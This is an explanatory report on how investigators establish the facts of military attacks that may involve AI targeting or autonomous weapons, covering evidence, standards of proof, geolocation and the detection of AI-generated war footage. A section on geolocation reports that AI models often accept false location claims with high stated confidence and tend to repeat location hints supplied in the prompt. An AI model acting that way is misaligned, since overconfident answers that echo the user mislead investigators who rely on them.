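# Establishing the facts of AI-enabled military attacks for accountability

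## What has to be proved when AI may have played a part in an attack

When a military attack kills civilians, somebody has to work out from wreckage, images, witnesses and records what happened and who is accountable. Militaries, UN bodies, reporters and courts have done this work for decades. More recently, software has begun to do some of what soldiers used to do. Some programs steer a weapon, some pick what it hits, and others sift surveillance data and propose targets to officers. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States used one such program to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before.

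Software leaves little trace where the weapon lands. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that autonomy may be just one setting on a drone that people otherwise fly by remote control. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, commented on a UN report about drones in Libya in *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, writing that "An autonomous drone looks just like a non-autonomous one." Similarly, a missile of a given type leaves the same crater whether or not an officer launched it because a program suggested the target.

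### Five separate questions

An investigator has to keep five questions apart:

1. What harm occurred? Who died or suffered injury, what did the attack destroy, and where and when?
2. Which weapon caused it?
3. Who fired it? Lawyers call this attribution: showing which state, unit or person carried out the attack.
4. What was the machine role? Did software navigate, track, recommend, select or fire?
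5. What did the people involved know, and what did they do?

Answering one of these questions usually leaves the next one open. If a building has collapsed, satellite images from before and after can establish that it fell within a certain few days, but the United Nations manual for investigators, *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions*, cautions that they may not capture how the incident unfolded. A fragment in the rubble may identify the weapon but not who fired it, since both sides may own that model. Knowing who fired does not establish whether AI played a part. According to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), the press reported within two weeks of the Tomahawk strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that US military investigators provisionally held their own side responsible. That finding could not by itself establish whether software had helped to put the school on a target list.

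Even a complete account of what the software did does not establish what the people using it knew and did. Two officers might receive the same mistaken recommendation from the same program. One spends an hour checking it against recent imagery before approving it. The other approves it in ten seconds, despite having heard that week that the program's map was out of date. A court might well treat the officers differently, even though the software did the same thing in both cases.

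The rules of war, or international humanitarian law, do not forbid every attack that kills civilians. A commentary in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, explains that such harm can be lawful if the attacker did not aim at civilians, if the harm was not excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expected, and if the attacker followed the other rules. An investigator therefore has to find out what people expected before they fired. That is harder when a weapon's behavior depends on what it meets after launch, because its user may not know exactly when, where or against whom it will use force.

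Lawyers disagree about how much harder AI makes it to prove intent. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sets out two views. The first is that the cause of a death may lie in complicated code, too far from any human decision for an investigator to infer intent from it. The second is that the weapon carries out its user's intent, since somebody programmed it to attack a certain kind of target under certain conditions. The second view seems right for a weapon that worked as it was set to. It helps much less when the weapon mistook a tractor for a tank. The investigator then needs to know how often the weapon had made that mistake before and who had heard about it.

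### Three kinds of system, and where each leaves evidence

"AI-enabled" covers systems that do very different things, and the evidence sits in different places for each.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once it is activated. Much of the evidence is in the weapon: the airframe, its camera and processors, the radio link (or the lack of one), and any flight log that survives in memory. Investigators can sometimes recover these without the attacker's help, since armies that use drones in large numbers lose many of them. But Kallenborn warns that military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, and that investigators often have no reference copy of the hardware and software for comparison. The record of who activated the weapon, when, and with what settings is more likely to be with the unit that used it than in the wreck.

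Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon onto a target during its last seconds of flight, often after a person has marked that target. It may use the same camera and the same kind of chip as an autonomous weapon. The difference is whether a person chose the target, which the components alone do not show. UNIDIR drew roughly the same distinction, placing a drone that only locks onto an object and follows it through its camera closer to a heat-seeking missile than to a weapon that chooses its own targets. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the code and settings, or evidence from the operator, such as a control station recording of someone marking the target.

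Wreckage is almost useless for establishing the role of a decision-support system, which is software that gathers data and recommends targets or weapons to people, who then decide. Maven Smart System, which the US military used in Iran, is a good example because so much about it is public. According to CSIS, the system drew on 179 data sources when US Central Command used it in 2024. Image-recognition models search satellite and drone pictures and draw a yellow box around possible targets. Human analysts review and validate those labels. A user then picks a target, and the system proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

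Nearly every one of those steps could leave an entry in a database: the image, the label, the name of the analyst who accepted it, the ranked options, the order. Investigators call such a record an engagement log when it holds a system's data, its outputs and its operators' actions. The attacker holds all of these records, and none of them are at the crater. There may also be fewer witnesses, because fewer people handle each target. CSIS cites an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of about 20 people, working with Maven, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. With fewer witnesses, investigators have to rely more on the log.

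Logs let investigators see what went into an AI program and what came out, but often not why one led to the other, because many of these programs use machine learning, in which a system derives its own rules from examples. Bo and colleagues still treat digital records as an opportunity, and the British and American governments have both argued that automatic recording could make investigations easier. It could do so if the military keeps the records and lets outsiders read them.

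One attack can also combine these systems. A military staff might use decision-support software to choose a road to watch, send a loitering munition to it (a drone that circles an area and destroys itself by striking a target), and let terminal guidance take over once the operator has marked a truck. Investigators then need to establish the machine's role at each stage, and a recovered drone is evidence only about the last part of the sequence.

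### Who investigates, and what they can compel

Journalists and human rights groups are often the first to investigate, but they cannot compel anyone to provide evidence. They rely on witnesses, photographs of fragments, satellite images, posted videos and whatever officials choose to tell them. From these they can often establish the harm and the weapon used, and sometimes who fired it. Their reports can also prompt military inquiries, since some militaries open one when an outside allegation looks credible to them.

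UN commissions of inquiry and fact-finding missions have official standing, but they usually depend on governments' goodwill. The resolutions that create them urge governments to cooperate, but governments often withhold documents, close the border or frighten witnesses instead. Investigators have then interviewed refugees in neighboring countries and relied on public statements. According to the United Nations manual, a lack of cooperation has not stopped them from reaching conclusions. Bo and colleagues note one exception to this dependence on goodwill, when the UN Security Council backs the investigators with a binding decision.

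The manual also says that UN investigators should generally photograph, film and draw physical objects that might become evidence in a criminal case, rather than collect them. They may take an object only in exceptional circumstances, for example when it would otherwise vanish, and must then document its handling. This makes sense for a shell casing, but for a drone it may leave an inquiry with clear pictures of a circuit board and no access to the data in its memory.

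Militaries have the best access to evidence because they can order their own people to answer questions and can open their own databases. Bo and colleagues describe several kinds of internal inquiry: routine assessments after a strike, safety investigations into technical failures, administrative investigations that establish facts, and criminal investigations. States have wide discretion over how to run them and rarely publish the details. Critics have complained that recordings are missing, that investigators tend to believe military sources over civilian ones, and that they treat every incident as a one-off. Treating incidents separately is a mistake if the same software fault is behind several of them.

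The Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect people in war, require every member state to search for people suspected of the gravest violations, whatever their nationality, and either try them or hand them over. In practice, a national prosecutor's power to demand documents mostly stops at the border, and in many of these cases the documents are in another country.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offenses under a treaty called the Rome Statute. Its prosecutor may collect evidence, question people and ask states to cooperate. Its judges can authorize investigative steps inside a member state without that state's cooperation, but only if the state is plainly unable to act on a request because no competent authority is available. At trial, judges can require witnesses and documents, with the help of states if necessary. A state may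 object on national security grounds, and the treaty then sets out a long process for seeking a compromise, such as summaries, redactions or closed hearings. If that fails, the judges can order disclosure in some situations. In others, they can only draw an inference about the missing fact and report the state's failure to cooperate.

The investigators who face the fewest constraints mostly lack the records, which are held by the institution under suspicion. Outsiders may be able to establish the facts when an autonomous weapon has crashed in the open, but when the attack involved a decision-support system, they usually need a leak, a lawsuit or a cooperative government.

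### Standards of proof

A standard of proof is how sure a body must be before it makes a finding. The main ones run, from the least strict to the strictest, roughly like this:

| Standard | What it requires | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Reliable material, in line with other verified facts, that tends to show the event happened | Some UN inquiries, such as the one on Darfur (2004) |
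| Reasonable grounds to believe | Enough reliable and consistent information for an ordinarily prudent person to believe it | Many UN inquiries; arrest warrants at the ICC |
| Substantial grounds to believe | Enough evidence on each charge to justify a trial | Confirmation of charges at the ICC |
| Balance of probabilities | The claim is more likely true than not | A few UN inquiries, such as the one on Libya (2011) |
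| Fully conclusive evidence | The judges are fully convinced | The International Court of Justice, for charges as grave as genocide |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Near-certainty | Criminal convictions |

The standards are less clearly separated and ordered in practice than in the table. UN inquiries have described reasonable suspicion and reasonable grounds so similarly that it is hard to think of a case that would meet one and fail the other. The Rome Statute does not rank "substantial grounds" against a balance of probabilities, so the order of those two is a judgment. It is also not obvious that fully conclusive evidence is easier to produce than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The UN mission on Israel's 2010 raid on an aid flotilla said that it applied a balance of probabilities, but explained that its members had to feel "sure of their conclusions", which requires much more than 51% confidence.

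The standards at the top of the table are low partly because, according to the United Nations manual, a commission's choice of standard may depend on the information it can reach. Whatever the standard, investigators should look for corroboration under the manual, ideally from two further independent and reliable sources, though one may be enough when the original source is strong. Aksenova and Bergsmo also point to a difference in purpose, since a criminal trial deals strictly with individual responsibility, while a fact-finding mission pursues whatever its mandate sets out. The same evidence can therefore support a UN finding and fall short in a criminal court without either body having made a mistake.

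### A state's responsibility and a person's guilt

The same attack can lead to two different findings, that a state broke its obligations and that a particular person committed a crime.

The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, the standard text on the subject, sets two conditions for state responsibility. The conduct must be attributable to the state, and it must breach one of the state's international obligations. An investigator need not name the individual who carried out the attack if it is clear whose forces that person belonged to. Criminal guilt, however, requires a named defendant and proof of that person's state of mind. Bo and colleagues conclude that a person who used an autonomous weapon meaning to hit civilians, or knowing that it would cause excessive harm to them, could be guilty of a war crime. It remains in dispute whether recklessness,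 meaning taking a serious risk without wanting the result, is enough. Much of what could go wrong with AI falls in that disputed area, such as an officer trusting the software a little too readily.

When an attack involves software, investigators may also have to examine the conduct of people who were nowhere near it. A developer may have written the faulty code in peacetime, and war crimes law applies only to conduct with a sufficient connection to an armed conflict. To convict the developer of assisting a crime under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor would also have to prove that he or she acted for the purpose of facilitating it, and few developers will have had that purpose.

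When Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide before the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, Serbia argued that a court must establish an individual's guilt under criminal law before anyone could hold the state responsible. The judges disagreed. The Court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) records their conclusion that a state can be responsible for genocide without any individual's conviction, and that this responsibility is not criminal in nature. A case against a state is still no easier to prove when the accusation is that grave, because the judges demanded fully conclusive evidence both that the crime had occurred and that it was attributable to Serbia.

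Holding the state responsible may still be the better fit for software failures. The Just Security commentary argues that harm involving AI is perhaps more likely to come from poor training, too little testing or too much reliance on one kind of data than from one person's malice. No single defendant did any of those things alone, and the evidence for them comes more from test reports, training schedules and earlier complaints than from the log of the strike itself.

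### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Standards of proof set how strongly the evidence as a whole must support a claim. Forensic scientists express how much one piece of evidence adds as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose investigators first think it four times as likely that a soldier was flying a drone as that the drone chose its own target. The odds that the drone was autonomous are then 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. In the burnt wreck, they find no trace of a receiver for an operator's commands. They judge this eight times as probable if the drone was autonomous as if someone was flying it. They don't set the ratio higher because the fire may have destroyed the receiver, or the pilot may have used a fiber-optic cable. Multiplying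 the odds by 8 gives 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, which raises the probability that the drone was autonomous to about 67%.

The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are hard to estimate. The calculation also compares only two explanations, and there may be a third. A drone that flies to coordinates a person entered before launch needs no receiver either, so investigators who overlook that possibility will overstate the case for autonomy. They can multiply in a second piece of evidence only if it is independent of the first, so two copies of one soldier's video count as one piece. An independent source with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the odds from 2 to 1 to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

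Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 is equally probable whether or not a claim is true, so it does not make the claim more or less likely. A crater may be strong evidence of which weapon caused the harm, but its ratio is about 1 on whether software proposed the target, however carefully anyone measures the crater.

Courts do not express their standards of proof as percentages. The Rome Statute requires judges to be "convinced" of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the International Court of Justice asks to be "fully convinced". Judges look at the evidence together and give reasons for believing or doubting it. It is hard to see what starting odds a criminal court could use for a defendant whom it must presume innocent. The ratio is more useful earlier, when investigators are deciding which evidence to pursue. An authentic log from the weapon could shift the odds on whether a machine played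 a part by a factor of hundreds, while a third video of the explosion would probably not change them.

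## Preserving footage and fixing its place and time

A video of an explosion rarely shows what software did, but it can show where and when the explosion happened. Investigators need the place and time to match the attack to a satellite image or to an entry in a military's engagement log. Establishing them is the core of open-source investigation, which uses material anyone can obtain. The usual reference is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), written by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. Civil society groups can also use *Documenting International Crimes and Human Rights Violations for Criminal Accountability Purposes* (2022), a set of do's and don'ts issued jointly by Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court.

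### Capturing a post

Investigators first look for the earliest upload. An important clip may appear in hundreds of posts within hours, and the copies tend to get worse as other accounts crop them, add captions or say they show a different town. Investigators run still frames through reverse image search engines, search for the caption's words in the local language, and sort the results by time of posting. OHCHR prefers to call the earliest result the "first copy found online", because someone may have deleted an earlier post or the clip may have circulated in private messaging groups before anyone made it public.

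That search can take days, and the post may disappear before it is finished. OHCHR therefore advises investigators to capture the most reliable version they know of and keep looking for a better one. Graphic footage, which can be strong evidence of a crime, is among the most likely to disappear.

For online footage to be used in court, OHCHR's minimum is to save the web address, the page's HTML source code (the text from which a browser builds the page) and an image of the full page with the date and time. The source code holds much that the visible page leaves out, sometimes including the exact upload time. Investigators should also save the media file in its original format where they can, any comments that help to explain it, and a note of who made the capture and from which IP address. The computer's clock needs to agree with a time server, because a wrong clock can make the capture appear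 older than the post, which a defense lawyer could use to challenge it.

The investigator then computes a hash, a short code that changes if the file changes. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and altering a single pixel produces a completely different code. If an expert computes the hash again five years later and gets the same code, the file has not changed since the investigator first hashed it.

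A matching hash does not prove that the video was genuine when the investigator found it. Hashes also don't help much in finding copies on other platforms, because each platform re-encodes what it receives, so copies that look identical have different hashes. Anyone who can edit both the file and the log can alter the file and record a new hash, so it is safer for a second person or an outside organization to hold the original hash too.

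From then on, investigators log every step to keep the chain of custody, the record of who held the evidence, when, and what they did to it. An invented log for one video might run like this:

| Time (UTC) | Who | Action | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 21, 12:40 | Analyst A | Captured page, source code and video | Computed and recorded |
| June 21, 12:52 | Analyst A | Put the original in read-only storage and sent a copy to a second office | Both match |
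| June 22, 08:15 | Analyst B | Made a working copy and brightened 140 frames | Original matches; working copy has a new hash |
| September 4, 09:00 | Analyst C | Ran a routine check of stored files | Match |

Analyst B brightened a working copy because OHCHR wants the original left unaltered. OHCHR also passes on IT specialists' advice to keep at least three copies, on at least two types of storage, with one in a different place. Analyst C's check is needed because disks and tapes decay, and a damaged file may look fine until someone needs it.

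Preserving a video can endanger the person who filmed it. During the 2026 war with Iran, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026), governments across the Gulf detained dozens of people while trying to suppress images of Iranian drone attacks. A video file may contain the phone's coordinates, and even without them, careful geolocation can narrow the camera's position to a single balcony. Investigators may therefore need to leave the exact location out of the public version and store the name of the person filming separately from the footage. They should also mask their internet connections and use invented online identities so that nobody watching can work out which accounts interest them.

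Contact with witnesses also carries risks. At an October 2022 briefing on the guidelines, civil society experts spent much of the discussion on how to take first accounts without over-documentation and re-traumatization (Eurojust, *Civil society organisations briefed on guidelines for documenting core international crimes*, 2022). If five groups each interview the same survivor, the survivor may relive the attack each time and give slightly different accounts that a defense lawyer can compare.

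### What platforms remove, and who keeps copies

Platforms delete evidence for several reasons. In 2019 the Syrian archivist Hadi Al Khatib said that YouTube had removed more than 200,000 videos of the Syrian government bombing its own people, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *YouTube takedowns are making it hard to document war crimes* (2019). Sanctions led to a more recent loss. *YouTube Quietly Erased More Than 700 Videos Documenting Israeli Human Rights Violations* (Mazurov and Valdez, 2025) reported that YouTube had closed the accounts of three Palestinian human rights groups. According to TRT World, the removals came in early October 2025, shortly after the United States sanctioned the groups for cooperating with the International Criminal Court. The lost material included survivors' testimony and investigations of Israeli strikes.

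Footage that stays online has usually lost information too, because platforms convert uploads into formats that play smoothly. The conversion can strip out the metadata the phone recorded, including the time, the device and sometimes the coordinates. Any metadata in a downloaded copy may describe the converted file instead of the original. If investigators can safely reach the person who filmed, the file on that person's phone is far more useful than any download.

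Several archives now copy footage before it disappears. The largest to span several wars is probably run by Mnemonic, a German nonprofit that began in 2014 as the Syrian Archive. It holds over 30 million records from Syria, Ukraine, Sudan, Yemen and Iran, equal to more than 100 years of video, according to its entry in the International Aid Transparency Initiative register (IATI, 2026). Mnemonic says it contributed to the cases behind French arrest warrants for Syria's then president, Bashar al-Assad, and three other senior officials. In Ukraine, a separate project, the War Archive, has collected about 37 million unique media files, according to the site Ukrainian Photographers.

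Saving footage is much quicker than checking it. One person watching 100 years of video for 2,000 hours a year would need over 400 years, so most of it will stay unexamined until it is needed for a case. Archives also can't simply publish everything. In LawPod's *Nataliia Gladkova On The Ukrainian Archive*, Gladkova, who managed Mnemonic's 7.6 million Ukrainian records, discusses balancing the public's right to know with security, privacy and the needs of courts.

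General web archives are a weaker fallback than they used to be. The Internet Archive saves copies of ordinary web pages, but more than 340 US local news sites now limit its access, according to *historical record*, a series of Techdirt posts by Bode and Masnick. Many publishers fear that AI companies will take training data from the copies.

### Working out where

Geolocation means working out where an image was recorded from what it shows. The investigator starts with broad clues, such as the script on shop signs or the kind of electricity pylon, and narrows the search to a region or town. The investigator then looks for fixed landmarks that also appear on satellite images, such as a minaret, a water tower or the bend of a canal. One match is weak evidence, because many towns have a mosque beside a roundabout. In a convincing match, several features appear in the right order and at the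 right spacing, and everything on the map that should be visible in the frame is there.

Landmarks can also fix the camera's position. Suppose a water tower appears directly behind the left edge of a school. The camera must then be on the line through the tower and that edge. A second pair of objects that line up gives another line, and the camera stood where the two lines cross.

When an explosion is far from the camera, one video gives only its direction, so investigators need a second video from a different spot to find where the two directions cross. If the clip has its original sound, they can also use the delay between flash and bang to estimate the distance. Sound travels about 340 meters a second, so a bang three seconds after the flash came from roughly a kilometer away. For an investigation of Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran, the journalist Chris Osieck and colleagues combined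 geolocated footage with weather-satellite data on wind and smoke plumes, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

### Working out when

Chronolocation does the same for time, and the best-known method uses shadows. Take an invented video from eastern Ukraine, at 48° north and 37.5° east, in which a 3.0 m pole casts a 2.1 m shadow on flat ground. The pole, the shadow and the sun's ray form a right-angled triangle, so:

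tan(sun's elevation) = 3.0 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 1.43

That puts the sun about 55° above the horizon. Suppose other evidence fixes the date as June 21. A standard formula from astronomy then links elevation to time:

sin(elevation) = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(hour angle)

The declination is the latitude where the sun passes directly overhead that day, which on June 21 is 23.4° north. The hour angle measures how far the sun is from its highest point, at 15° for each hour. Here it is 31.5°, or 2 hours and 6 minutes. The sun peaked at 12:32 local time, so the video was filmed at either 10:26 or 14:38.

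The shadow's direction distinguishes between the two possible times. At 10:26 the sun is in the southeast and the shadow points northwest, on a compass bearing of 303°. At 14:38 it points northeast, on a bearing of 57°. If geolocation has already shown that the street in the video runs due north, the investigator only has to check whether the shadow points to the west or east side of the street.

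Real measurements are less exact because investigators usually estimate both lengths from pixels. If each could be off by 10 cm, the sun's elevation could be anything from 52.8° to 57.2°. The footage could then have been filmed between 10:11 and 10:42 or between 14:22 and 14:53. Sloping ground adds to the error. If the street slopes down from the pole at 5°, the shadow is longer than on flat ground, and an investigator who missed the slope would be about 12 minutes off.

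Shadow length is least useful around midday, when the sun's height hardly changes. A 1.4 m shadow from the same pole, with the same 10 cm errors, fits any time from 11:31 to 13:33. Shadow direction works much better then, because around noon on that date it swings about 1° every two minutes. An investigator who can read the shadow's bearing to within 5° can fix the time to within about 9 minutes, without knowing the pole's height.

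Software can also run this check. Li and colleagues (2018) inferred the sun's position from a single shadow and compared it with the position implied by a photo's claimed time and place. Zhang and Wang (2026) report in *GeoContext* that this method flagged 91.5% of falsified photographs.

Shadows alone cannot establish the date, because the sun takes almost the same path across the sky on May 21 as on July 23. Investigators therefore look for evidence of the earliest and latest times the event could have happened. The first posting gives the latest possible time, provided they convert it from the time zone their browser displays. If the first copy in the example went up at 13:00, the afternoon window is ruled out, whichever way the shadow seems to point. Weather records help when the video shows rain, wet streets or low cloud. Satellite images from before and after the event narrow the date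 further.

Access to satellite images depends on companies and governments. Planet Labs, which photographs most of the world's land about once a day, began delaying its images of the Gulf region on March 6, 2026, six days after the strike on the Minab school. On April 4 it made the blackout indefinite and backdated it to March 8. It said the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold pictures of the area. The open-source investigator Benjamin Strick told Columbia Journalism Review that the blackout removes independent checks in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when competing accounts are still unsettled.

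Investigators found partial substitutes. Some bought single images from Airbus for a few hundred dollars each, and Bellingcat, an investigative group that works from public material, used radar data from a European satellite to map damage. *Washington Post* reporters worked with pictures that Iran, an obviously interested party, had released of its strikes on US bases. They compared these with older Planet images and lower-resolution European ones, and the damage matched. In a separate search of Planet's older images, they found ten damaged or destroyed structures that Iran's release had not shown. In total, they counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 sites.

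### How accurately people and AI models geolocate images

AI models now beat untrained people at guessing roughly where an image comes from. In *GeoAgent* (2026), six Indian undergraduates, ranging from beginners to experienced players of the geography game GeoGuessr, had average errors of between 1,720 and 3,751 km. The best of them named the right country 46.8% of the time and the right city 4.3% of the time. Two small commercial models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3.0 Flash, did clearly better.

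Students are a low bar, though, and an investigator needs a street. The results at finer scales are more modest:

- *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives figures for GPT-5.2 on a standard set of photos. It placed 32.6% of them within 10 km and 48.8% within 200 km.
- In *Where on Earth?* (2025), the best of 13 models with web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 56.32% accuracy. Models scored up to 42.7% higher in some regions than in others, and searching the web did not reliably help when a picture held few clues.
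- Bellingcat ran 24 models on its own holiday photos in August 2025 and scored each answer from 0 to 10. Google's AI Mode came first, and GPT-5 did worse than an older OpenAI model, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. One photo showed a Ferris wheel behind the dunes at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands. Several older models chose another Dutch resort that also has a Ferris wheel, and GPT-5 chose France.

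Developers have since replaced many of these models, and newer ones may well do better. Checking a claimed location is closer to an investigator's job than guessing one, and the results for checking are more worrying. Zhang and Wang showed five models street-level photos from 30 cities and asked whether each photo was taken within 150 m of a claimed spot. They scored the answers with d′, a standard measure of how well a judge separates true claims from false ones. With equal numbers of each, an unbiased judge with a d′ of 1 would be right about 69% of the time. None of the five models reached 1 at the precision a practical check would need. When a model wrongly accepted a claim, it stated a confidence of 80% or more in 83.8% of cases. The photos came from busy city centers, and I expect a front-line village with little street-level imagery to be harder.

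In the same experiments, the researchers gave each model a true but vague hint, such as "I took this near X", and asked for the location. When the picture was hard to read, the typical answer was as far from the true location as X was, so the model was in effect repeating the hint. An investigator who mentions the suspected town in the prompt may simply get that town as the answer. Warning the model that the hint might be wrong helped only when the picture was clear.

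Human experts are still better than AI models at explaining their answers. *GeoRC*, a 2026 benchmark, collected the reasoning of three champion GeoGuessr players, including the reigning world champion.

The gap in accuracy between experts and models may be small, but in *GeoRC* (2026) even the best model was worse than the champions at supporting its answers with specific details from the image. Another analyst can check details such as a road marking or a type of roof, but not coordinates given without evidence. Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat, quoted in Willison (2025), compared using the models to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one, which makes the job faster but still requires the cook to check the result.

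### Where the work goes wrong

Old footage with a new caption is probably the most common trap. A real video of a strike from another year or war passes every test for fakery, including the tests for AI-generated video. Searching for the earliest upload catches most of these videos. When that fails, the scene may help. If a building that stands in the video has already collapsed in a satellite image from last spring, the video is older than the image.

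Trimmed clips are harder to spot because nothing in them is false. A clip that starts at the explosion may leave out the rocket crew who fired from the same courtyard a minute earlier. Footage from a drone's own camera may leave out when an operator marked the target, which could be the best evidence of the machine's role. OHCHR accepts that an incomplete clip can still prove something, but the gap may reduce its weight. Investigators should save the longest version they can find and ask whoever filmed it whether there is more.

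Investigators also copy one another, often without noticing. Three news outlets may confirm a location that all of them took from one social media account. An analyst who starts from a colleague's coordinates tends to find features that fit them, much as the models repeated the hints they were given. A simple remedy is to have a second analyst geolocate the video without seeing the first answer, and to record both results even if they differ.

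Some investigations reach the right answer but leave a record too thin for a court. The file may hold a screenshot without a web address, a link that has since died, or a location with no account of how anyone found it. Judges may well ask about these gaps, since *Evaluating Digital Open Source Imagery* (Vazquez Llorente, Zarmsky and Murray, 2024) introduced a guide to this kind of material for them. OHCHR notes that the head of an investigation often has to testify and must be able to explain what the whole team did, and this is difficult three years later if nobody wrote it down.

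A careful archive of footage can still mislead about the wider pattern of attacks. OHCHR warns that people without phones, money or a good connection post less, and that women in some places share a phone with male relatives. A village with no videos in the archive may have been struck as often as a town with hundreds.

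## Telling real footage from AI-generated footage

A hash cannot show whether a program invented a video before an investigator saved it, so investigators also have to test the content.

When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, fact-checkers at EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, at first found none of the recycled clips they expected. Iranians were posting so many real pictures that they largely crowded out fakes, though some people wrongly called the real pictures fake. Within about a day, after Iran had fired back, AI-generated videos appeared showing Tel Aviv in ruins.

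The problem grew after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. In the first two weeks, The New York Times counted more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos, which together reached millions of people, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral*. One motive was money, because X pays users whose posts draw large audiences. In March, X said it would temporarily suspend users from its payment program if they posted unlabeled AI videos of armed conflict, according to a BBC Verify report republished by MyJoyOnline.

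Synthetic clips often circulate alongside old footage. Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’* (2026) describes a video that mixed fake clips with old footage from Lebanon and Gaza. A week earlier, the British charity reported in *Video compilation includes fake video of crying Ukrainian soldier* (2026) that the fake soldier video was going around Facebook again. Some files are only partly synthetic. The Israeli prime minister's official account posted a video of him addressing Iranians in Farsi, which he does not speak. EBU's *AI on the frontlines*, a round-up of fact-checks by European public broadcasters, reports that an AI-generated voice was added to real footage.

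### Three fakes of real attacks

On June 23, 2025, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran. A six-second black-and-white clip that looked like security-camera footage showed the prison gate blowing up. Israel's foreign minister shared it, and The New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD used it before withdrawing it. DW's *Fact check* (2025) compared the clip with a 2023 photograph of the gate and found the same missing tiles and bare shrubs. Shrubs in Tehran have leaves in June, and pictures of the real damage that week showed leafy trees. Somebody probably made the clip from the old photograph with a program that turns still images into video. CBS News also reported that the sign above the door was wrong.

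Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab traced how the clip spread (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025, *We Say You Want a Revolution*). They found that a fake profile on X had posted it at 12:05 Tehran time, when the strikes were reportedly still under way and a minute before the first genuine video they could find. The profile belonged to a network of more than 50, and the researchers judged that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran the network. An early post usually suggests that somebody was at the scene, but the timing of this one suggested advance knowledge of the attack.

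A cruder clip of a missile hitting Tel Aviv drew more than a million views on X in March 2026. DW's *Fact check* (2026) pointed out that rooftop antennas collapse before the missile arrives and that one building topples onto another without damaging it.

A third fake imitated satellite images, which investigators often use to check other footage. Posts claimed that two pictures showed Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, before and after an Iranian strike. According to AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, the "before" picture was a Google Maps image of a US naval base in Bahrain, and the "after" picture contained buildings that were missing from the first. Google's SynthID tool also detected the invisible watermark that Google's image generators add.

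All three fakes showed places that had really come under attack. Israel confirmed that it had bombed the prison, Iranian missiles hit Tel Aviv, and Al Jazeera reported that two missiles had struck Al Udeid. An investigator who checked only whether the attacks had happened would have accepted all three.

### What each test can show

Visible errors are the quickest thing to look for, but newer generators make fewer of them and reposting blurs the ones that remain. When Full Fact examined grainy clips of explosions, it found a much sharper early version on Instagram in which the glitches were easier to see. This is another reason to search for the first upload.

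People are not good at telling real footage from AI-generated footage without help. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 reviewers judged real footage of wars, disasters and other crises, mixed with AI-generated versions of the same scenes. They recognized 60.3% of the generated clips and wrongly called 22.8% of the real ones generated. They caught only 40.7% of the clips from Seedance 2.0, the generator whose clips were hardest to detect. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists on 22 clips. Overall accuracy was 54.7%, barely above the 54.5% a viewer would have scored by calling every clip fake, and the specialists did no better than the students. An investigator who can study a clip frame by frame should do better, but probably not well enough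 to rely on viewing alone.

Physical consistency is a stronger test because it is hard to fake. Two experts examined a video from Minab, the site of the school strike, that shows a missile in flight, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hany Farid, who teaches digital forensics at Berkeley, plotted the missile's position frame by frame and found that it followed a straight path, which would have been hard to fake because the camera was moving. Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo looked for signs of AI generation and found none.

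A source search looks for the material a clip was made from. It exposed the Evin and Al Udeid fakes, though DW noted that changing the Evin clip to black and white and lowering its quality hampered reverse image searches. A search finds nothing when the forger started from a private photograph or a written prompt, so an empty result isn't evidence that the clip is real.

Real explosions in cities usually have several witnesses, so investigators can compare a video with footage from other angles. A second person's video should show the same smoke, collapse and order of events. Satellite images and photographs of the rubble can also help if investigators compare details. Investigators could settle whether the Evin clip was real by looking at the leaves on the trees, but not by confirming that a strike hit the prison.

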